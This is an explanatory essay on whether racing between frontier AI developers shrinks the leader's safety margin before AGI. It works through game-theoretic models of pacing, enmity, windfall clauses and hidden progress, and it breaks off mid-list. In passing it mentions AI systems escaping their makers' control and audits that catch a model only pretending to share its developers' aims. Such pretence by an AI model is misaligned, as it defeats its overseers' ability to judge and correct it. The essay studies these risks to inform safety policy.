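# The leading developer's safety margin in the last steps before AGI, and how racing shrinks it

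## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it, and so are Chinese companies. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many people who work for these developers think the last stretch before AGI could go badly, because a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and escape their control. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

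The claim is that close competition shrinks the leading developer's safety margin just when it matters most, in the last training steps before AGI. The safety margin is the delay, testing and safety work that a developer accepts beyond what the fastest route requires. Whoever is about to build AGI first decides how long those last steps take and how much testing goes into them. With no rival nearby, the leader can stop for months if something looks wrong, but with a rival two weeks behind, it would lose first place by doing so, so it waits less and tests less.

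The claim rests on five premises, and any one of them could be false while the other four are true.

1. Some developer is ahead. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a rival will have in June what the leader had in February, the lead is four months. With no lead at all, nobody has spare time to spend.
2. Much of the danger falls in the last steps. If it spreads evenly over years of development instead, the leader's conduct in the final months matters a good deal less.
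3. Delay in those steps buys safety. If extra months teach nobody anything useful, a short margin costs nothing.
4. The leader controls that delay. A government might order a halt or forbid one, and a thief who copies the model can carry on while its owner waits.
5. Close rivals shrink the delay. A developer might be careless for reasons of its own, such as overconfidence, and then removing its rivals wouldn't make it careful.

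The fifth premise has the longest history. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI wrote a version of it into its Charter. People usually believe it because first place might be extremely valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that if the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, fear of a rival winning could push even responsible developers to cut corners.

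### Where a developer can wait, test or stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as writing programs, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Staff then use the model inside the company, often for research on its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

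The final training steps are the last rounds of training and internal use that take a system from nearly AGI to AGI or beyond. They don't include release, because a model can do damage, or help build a more dangerous model, before customers have access to it.

A developer can hold back at any stage. It can delay pretraining, or pause later training to test the model. Anthropic has outlined a procedure for such pauses on its Alignment Science Blog. In that procedure, researchers audit the model at several points, using many methods in parallel. If they find warning signs, such as evidence that the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the training that shapes behaviour after pretraining) as far as necessary, and try again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan. Each rewind takes time that a less careful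 rival would not spend. After training, the developer can still keep the model from its own researchers, restrict how they use it, or withhold it from sale.

Internal use matters especially because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who describes it as a spectrum. At the mild end, models write code that filters training data, which companies have had them do for years. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, and no human takes part or understands what is going on.

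If a new model speeds up research, a pause before its internal use delays everything after it, while a pause in one training run may delay very little. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled both kinds of pause after Anthropic announced one of each. Anthropic said it would delay a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing so until AGI and beyond, the model forecasts a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a safety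 margin shouldn't be measured by the length of an announced pause.

### When a delay makes things safer

The second and third premises are about how danger builds up over time. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an example: a hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, amounts to a probability of about 11 percent. (It is a little under 12 because each month's 1 percent applies only if the earlier months went well.)

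Gan applies this to the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In Gan's scenario the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when capability is highest and rising fastest. So an average month in that final stretch is fifteen times as dangerous as an average month before it. These figures express the second premise in numbers, but they are assumptions that Gan calls illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

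Risk has two sources, and a delay affects them differently. State risk comes from having a system of a given capability and grows with the time spent in that condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Without efforts to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition, in this case training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in the book *Superintelligence*.

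Gan combines the two in one formula:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here F is the system's capability and v is how fast it rises. The term h(F) is the state risk at that capability, k(F) × v is the step risk, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both risks down. If a developer stops training, v falls to zero and the step risk disappears until training resumes. The state risk remains because the existing model is still there, but it falls as researchers learn more about safety. They will also know more by the time stronger models arrive.

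So whether waiting helps depends on S. If safety researchers learn nothing during the delay, every extra month adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so the developer would have done better to hurry. Delay helps only if safety work makes real progress in the time gained.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this condition holds now but did not in 2023, when some people first called for a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so they gave little to study to alignment researchers, who work to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Current models give them plenty to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) extends this reasoning, arguing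 that time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety research. Racing takes away this late time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time to work with the systems at each level of capability.

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. If he is right, a leader could slow down for its entire lead of several months and still take a very large risk. Rivalry would then reduce safety somewhat, but might not determine whether the outcome is safe or disastrous.

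### Racing, pacing and equilibrium

Racing means developing at full speed whatever the state of safety work. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) formalize both terms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold rises at a steady rate between those two speeds, and danger begins when the more capable firm's system passes it. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, two equally capable firms at the threshold must also develop at half speed to stay there. A firm that is ahead may instead race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. The danger continues during that pause because the firm's system is still above the threshold.

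Amodei uses "pacing" more loosely, to mean that training continues but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

Developers may race even if all of them would prefer to be careful. The standard explanation is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers are level, each can either do three months of extra testing or skip it, and each cares more about coming first than about the danger it adds by skipping. If both test, either one can win by skipping instead, and if both skip, neither wants to test alone because it would lose. Both skipping is therefore the equilibrium, even if both developers would be better off had both tested. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, suggest that real teams might reach such a point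 gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

The example's conclusion depends on its payoffs, though. If the added danger is large enough, a developer would prefer coming second to winning a race that is likely to end in catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh find that two profit-seeking firms can hold each other to a careful pace without government involvement when the risk of disaster is high enough. The fifth premise is therefore not true by definition, and how strongly it holds depends on what the developers believe about the danger.

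### Spending a lead

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its only rival, and the rival is racing. The leader can spend up to four months on extra testing and safety work and still finish first. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the leader can spend at most two weeks. If its engineers then need three months to fix a problem, it must either leave most of the work undone or let the rival pass. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, four months of safety work would cut the hazard at each later level of capability by about 29 percent, while two weeks would cut it by about 4 percent.

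If a rival takes a month for its own testing, a leader who is four months ahead has five months to spend on safety instead of four. A rule that binds every developer can therefore do more than one developer's good intentions. Leads can also shrink without warning. A rival that uses AI to double its research speed cuts a four-month lead to two, because it now needs only two months to reach the leader's present capability. A rival that steals the leader's model eliminates the lead at once.

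People often confuse three questions: who finishes first, how much safety margin the winner could take and still finish first, and how much it would choose to take. The following cases separate these questions. In each case, the rival takes no safety margin.

| Rival is behind by | Leader spends on safety | Who finishes first | Margin behind the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | Leader, by 1 month | 3 months |
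| 4 months | 10 days | Leader, by more than 3 months | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 10 days | Leader, by about 4 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 3 months | Rival | None |

In two of these cases, the first AGI comes after ten days of extra safety work. The leader with a two-week lead could hardly have done more without losing it, but the leader with a four-month lead could have done far more and didn't want to, so its rival's closeness doesn't explain its haste. Someone who knows only that the work took ten days can't tell these cases apart. The case where the leader spends three months on safety work with a two-week lead has a different problem, because a less careful developer overtakes it and completes the last steps.

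Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks four scenarios by political will and the time it allows for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a determined US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. In the worst scenario there is hardly any will, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

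A company with a lead also has reasons not to use all of it. One plan, summarised in the post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, is for a responsible company that is between one and twelve months ahead. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It keeps the rest because the systems that take over will also need time to proceed safely. The plan comes with a guess that this won't happen, and that companies will push capabilities past the point where they ought to stop.

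Amodei is more hopeful about what developers will choose. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on such choices, including whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is a chief executive's account of the company's own record.

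## Models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

Researchers have modeled the fifth premise, that close rivals shrink the leader's delay, mathematically more often than any of the others. In the simplest models, each developer picks one level of safety and keeps it to the end. Most of this work starts from the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*.

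In that model, n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse a rival's safe success is for the team than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model and point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are old enemies or because the technology gives the winner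 so much power that losing is terrible whoever wins. So two companies on good terms could still have high enmity in this sense.

The model draws each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. If µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh what a team can gain by skipping precautions. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the least careful one wins.

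### How a lead turns into safety

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

- If it undercuts the leader, it wins and gets about s − Δ, the chance that its own less careful project succeeds.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e).

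It is indifferent when these are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead Δ is at least e. If it took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by undercutting it. Taking fewer would add risk without benefiting the leader, which would win anyway.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 in the second case, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to that team, while losing would be worth only 0.3, so it would undercut the leader.

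If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety also halves, to 0.1 or 0.2. A closer race therefore reduces safety even when the leader isn't reckless. Once the lead equals e, the leader already takes every precaution, so a larger lead doesn't increase safety further.

Enmity matters so much because it affects how many precautions the rival takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues work out that in this model the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. With e = 1, the rival takes no precautions, and the leader can take only 0.2, the size of its lead, without falling behind. With e = 0.5, the rival takes 0.2, so the leader can take 0.4. Similarly, a month that a rival spends on testing gives the leader an extra month.

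### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate, for three situations, the chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be.

With no information, teams don't know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut raises its expected payoff by ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en).

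With private information, each team knows only its own capability x. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful. With public information everyone knows everything, and the leader chooses Δ/e. For low values of µ, the chance of disaster is:

- no information: 1 − µ/(en)
- private information: 1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

"Low" means below en, en − e + 1 and e respectively. Above those values the risk goes on falling under private and public information, and it is zero with no information. The formulas give these results for a few settings:

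| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Halving enmity or doubling µ lowers the risk in every column. The technology largely determines µ, so it is hard to change, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions brings little advantage. They think enmity is easier to change, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

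Under public information, adding teams raises the risk only because it narrows the average gap between the top two. That average is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. The leader's safety level depends only on e and on Δ, the actual gap, so if the leader already knows that its nearest rival is 0.2 behind, closing down the team in fifth place does not change the leader's safety level.

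Under private information, adding teams can even lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from about 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks at these values and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that knowledge can be dangerous, since the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether public information is worse than private depends on the model's settings, as the last two rows of the table show. When capabilities are public, a close second team is enough to make the leader cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if its capability is low, which means that every other team's is low too. If µ is large, this is much rarer than having a close second team.

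In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research resembled the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Developers who now publish test scores for each new model know much more about how their capabilities compare.

### When the faster team can still lose

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, so the smallest edge is worth having. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k is a team's score, its chance of winning against one rival is

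exp(m × k) / [exp(m × k) + exp(m × rival's k)]

They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a developer with a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. At m = 0, luck alone decides the winner, so no developer has a reason to skip a precaution.

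More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also largely determines whether races are riskier when states know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, but two that learn they are close cut safety drastically. When decisiveness is high, the harm in the second case outweighs the benefit in the first. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above roughly 6, and safer when it is below.

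Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a race nears its end, because competitors learn what work remains and how long it will take. In their example, the atomic bomb, early estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time quite accurately. If AGI development follows the same path, a close rival does the most damage to safety just before the finish. But they concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and a race to AGI might stay unpredictable to the end.

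These results concern developers who can't react to one another, so they don't make secrecy good policy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

### Sharing the winner's profits

If enmity between developers causes the danger, a promise to share the prize might reduce it. O'Keefe and others proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI developers commit to giving away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model.

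The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. How much that helps depends on how firms value those causes. Let d be 0 if a firm finds the donation as good as keeping the money, and 1 if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. Losers benefit from the donations as well, so the gap between winning and losing narrows. Firms then behave as if enmity were

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × d)

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 again, and d = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2 without a clause. If all firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises to 0.32. If they all pledge about 87 percent, the leader can take every precaution. Even though the leader gives away that much, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65, because without the clause it would most likely have caused a disaster and collected nothing.

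For the same reason, Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe can only lose money by signing. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, to stop firms from waiting for others to sign.

Firms may not believe the winner's promise to pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms that sign early rarely want to leave after they learn who is ahead, but a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and avoid paying. This doubt weakens the clause during the race, because a second-placed firm that expects the winner to break its promise has as much enmity as before and will still undercut the leader on safety.

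### Firms that divide a budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

They find that if the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The number of competitors therefore matters in itself here, whereas in the 2013 model with public information it matters only because adding competitors brings the top two closer together.

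A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, but there is a 20 percent chance that it causes a disaster in which every firm loses 50. Building it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so a firm alone in the market would not build it. Now add a rival that will build AGI regardless. A firm that stays out expects −10, its expected loss from a disaster caused by the rival. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it expects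 0.5 × 8 − 10 = −6. It therefore joins, although both firms would prefer that AGI were never built.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar but stronger argument: because the catastrophe is shared, it cancels out of the conditions that determine each side's choice, and fear of coming second drives the decision instead. This holds in the invented example because the danger is 20 percent whoever wins. It doesn't hold in the 2013 model, where a team that cuts its own safety makes its own victory more dangerous and has to weigh that risk. How much a developer worries about disaster when deciding whether to race therefore depends on whether it believes its own care affects the risk.

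In the budget model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more money always brings AGI sooner. It reduces the danger when the market is below the critical size, because firms can spend it on safety as well as speed, but increases the danger when the market is above that size. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in a market of two or three firms and good in a crowded one. They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors would respond by slowing down. A cautious public project would have the same effect, according to UChicago Harris.

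### If disaster is much worse than losing

The 2013 model sets disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it treats human extinction as hardly worse than second place only when e is near 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives disaster a separate value of −C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. Converting this to the 2013 scale gives an enmity of W/(1 + C), so a greater fear of disaster lowers enmity in the model, just as friendship between the teams would. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and disaster is four times as bad as victory is good (C = 4), enmity is only 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 is fully safe.

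Roussel and colleagues also replace the sliding scale of safety with two options, because they think governments decide that way. Two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but it is slower. If the two are level, W = 1 and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give three outcomes:

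- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When the lead is moderate, the leader may pause while the laggard races anyway, which doesn't happen in the 2013 model. With a lead of 0.2, this occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader then loses about 38 percent of the time, but the chance of catastrophe is under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced, because the careful state still usually wins. The common argument that a leader's restraint merely hands victory to someone worse leaves out the cases where the leader pauses and still wins.

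*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a simpler calculation. It compares building alone with a pause that everybody keeps. Building alone is the worse option when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W here is the value of winning and D is the badness of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause as long as it is sure that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

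Two equilibria remain, one where both developers pause and one where both build. High stakes make an agreement possible but are not enough to produce one, and a developer that doubts its rival will pause has the same reason to race as before.

### Assumptions behind these results

All these models have one winner. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and the danger shrinks. Roussel and colleagues note that *Against racing to AGI* challenges the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. But developers' behaviour depends on what they believe about the prize while they are still competing for it. A race with no decisive winner also creates another problem, because the loser may go on to build its own AGI. If a careless rival finishes two weeks after a careful leader, the leader's precautions protect the world for only those two weeks, unless its system can prevent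 or contain the rival's.

In the 2013 model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. This makes the race more dangerous, because each team's precautions protect the world less and so each team has less reason to take them. If enmity is 1 and the teams know nothing about their capabilities, and if the two safety levels are weighted equally, each team can end up choosing half the safety it would otherwise have chosen.

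The LessWrong post makes what looks like the same change but reaches the opposite conclusion. If a loser's system can also cause doom, pausing becomes the only equilibrium across a range of high probabilities of doom. In the weighted average, a second team takes over part of a fixed amount of responsibility, whereas in the post, a developer who joins the race raises the total danger and so has a selfish reason to stay out. The post seems closer to AI developers' actual situation, where two uncontrolled systems are surely worse than one, but that holds only if the first doesn't take over or get switched off before the second exists.

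In the 2013 model, each unit of safety also reduces speed by a full unit. Real developers can get some safety without falling behind, because customers won't buy an AI system that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so competition pushes developers to fix such faults. The trade-off is much harder to avoid with tests for danger in a system that otherwise works well. *Against racing to AGI* argues that such tests lose much of their value if the developer won't hold back when they show a problem. Their benefit comes through delay, which is riskier for the developer when a rival is close enough to overtake it.

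The least realistic assumption is probably that each team chooses its safety level once, so the model shows only where a gradual trimming of precautions would end. The basic problem doesn't depend on firms calculating perfectly, since Bova and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which firms learn from one another's success and also often ignore safety norms. But it does matter that teams can't change course. A real developer might take few precautions for years and then stop for three months because a test has gone badly. Its rival, seeing this, could use those months to overtake it, or could stop as well because the same test worries its own staff. Armstrong and colleagues' formula can't represent either response, since the second team has already decided how careful to be.

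## Models in which developers can speed up or slow down at any time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each see how capable the other is and change their own speed, between 0 and 1, at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability, while the safety threshold rises by g units a year through research that neither firm controls. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard rate. This rate may rise as that firm gets further above the threshold, but the less capable firm's progress does not raise it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

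Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(α × A − β × B)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

With the invented values g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.2, a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit by about 35 percent, and a year of full-speed work by its rival lowers that profit by about 18 percent.

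### Pacing together and racing together

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace at speed g, they stay safe forever and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the hazard begins at once. In years of current profit, each firm's future is worth

- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))
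- racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by slowing down. Here that growth is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the threshold is a hazard of about 5 percent a year. At λ = 0.1, pacing is worth 6.7 years of profit and racing is worth 5.

This doesn't yet show that the firms will pace, because it compares two futures in which both firms do the same thing, and neither firm can choose for both. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while its rival keeps its own. Checking this requires specifying the rival's complete strategy, including how it responds to every move.

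Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races. A firm that is ahead chooses a distance above the threshold (possibly zero), races to it, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If pausing would reduce its payoff too much, it races forever instead. Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are already slightly above it, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race. At λ = 0.1, "far" means safety would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up.

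Suppose two level firms are pacing together and one breaks away to race. Its rival sees this and races too, so neither gains a lead and the move only puts both in danger. Neither firm therefore benefits from breaking away as long as pacing together is worth more than racing together. Below 0.05, though, each firm does break away, because racing guarantees it at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

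If the rival always races, a firm level with it gains nothing by slowing, because the rival's system creates the danger anyway. A leader on the threshold can keep everyone safe by slowing, for as long as it stays ahead. But it then loses (1 − g)α of growth, which is more than in the joint comparison because its rival doesn't slow down in return. So it races if λ is below (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here.

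These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 0.05 | Racing; no equilibrium keeps level firms pacing forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 0.15 | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

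The table covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would have the same value as under the rising hazard.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing but may race anyway. The region's width is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, the hazard above which both firms would be better off pacing is still 0.05, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.5.

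In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with other values, a leader on the threshold is a tenth of a unit ahead. If it races at once, its future is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it slows until its rival draws level, its future is worth 0.370 when the rival then slows too, but only 0.340 when the rival races on. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

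### How the size of the lead matters

In this model, a closer rival can make the leader wait more, contrary to the claim under test that it makes the leader wait less. Fudenberg and Koh prove in an appendix that when both firms follow the pacing strategy, widening the gap never makes a leader switch from racing to pausing.

With the invented values and λ = 0.1, a leader on the threshold slows down only if its lead is less than about two years. With a larger lead, it races forever. If the leader is already above the threshold and safety would need a year to catch up, it pauses only if its lead is under ten months. At hazards above 0.15, a leader on the threshold slows down no matter how far behind its rival is.

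The leader accepts the cost of slowing down alone because its rival will also slow down once it catches up. If the leader moves at half speed, a rival two years behind takes four years to catch up, and the leader's profits suffer during that time. A rival one month behind takes only two months.

In the 2013 model, by contrast, a lead is useful only for finishing first, so the leader can use all of it for safety without losing anything. Here there is no finish, a lead earns money every day, and slowing down starts to shrink the lead immediately. Real developers are in both positions, because they sell their current models and many also expect an enormous prize for reaching AGI first. The fifth premise is therefore much more plausible for a developer who cares mainly about the prize than for one who cares mainly about this year's profits.

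### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.1 moves from the middle region into the region where constant racing is not an equilibrium. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the danger grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the larger risks later in a race.

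Fast safety research doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. The gap between capability and safety then grows only slowly during a race, so each firm sees little danger in racing.

"Low" risk here means low compared with the firms' profit growth. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms prefer to race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33 percent. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

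### When a firm can hide its progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees a breakaway as soon as it begins. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that develop models in private and deploy them after a lag of L years. Before deployment, a new model earns nothing and poses no danger, and the rival can't see it. A firm can therefore race unseen for L years and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival races once it finds out, but it never closes the gap because it can't go faster than full speed.

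In the middle region, therefore, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the invented values, the longest lag that allows pacing is about four years at a hazard of 0.1, but only eight months at 0.06. In eight months of secret racing, a firm gains the equivalent of four months of full-speed work, which is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even against a rival that never responded.

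The remedy is to show progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each firm, and they point out that the firms can benefit from committing to this.

The assumption that an undeployed model is harmless understates the danger of secrecy, because a model used internally can already do damage or speed up research. How long developers keep models to themselves is an empirical question.

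Earlier notice doesn't always help, however. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can't restart once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and profits follow the same formula as before, both stop when the hazard reaches α. Together they would do best to stop at α − β, but if one firm stopped that early, its rival would continue. With the invented values, they stop at a hazard of 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the hazard doubles with each year of development, they continue for 19 months too long and run an additional 25 percent risk of disaster.

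Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives late, and that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. Counting time in years, the results depend on the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped:

- At a delay of three years, both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium, though racing forever is one too.
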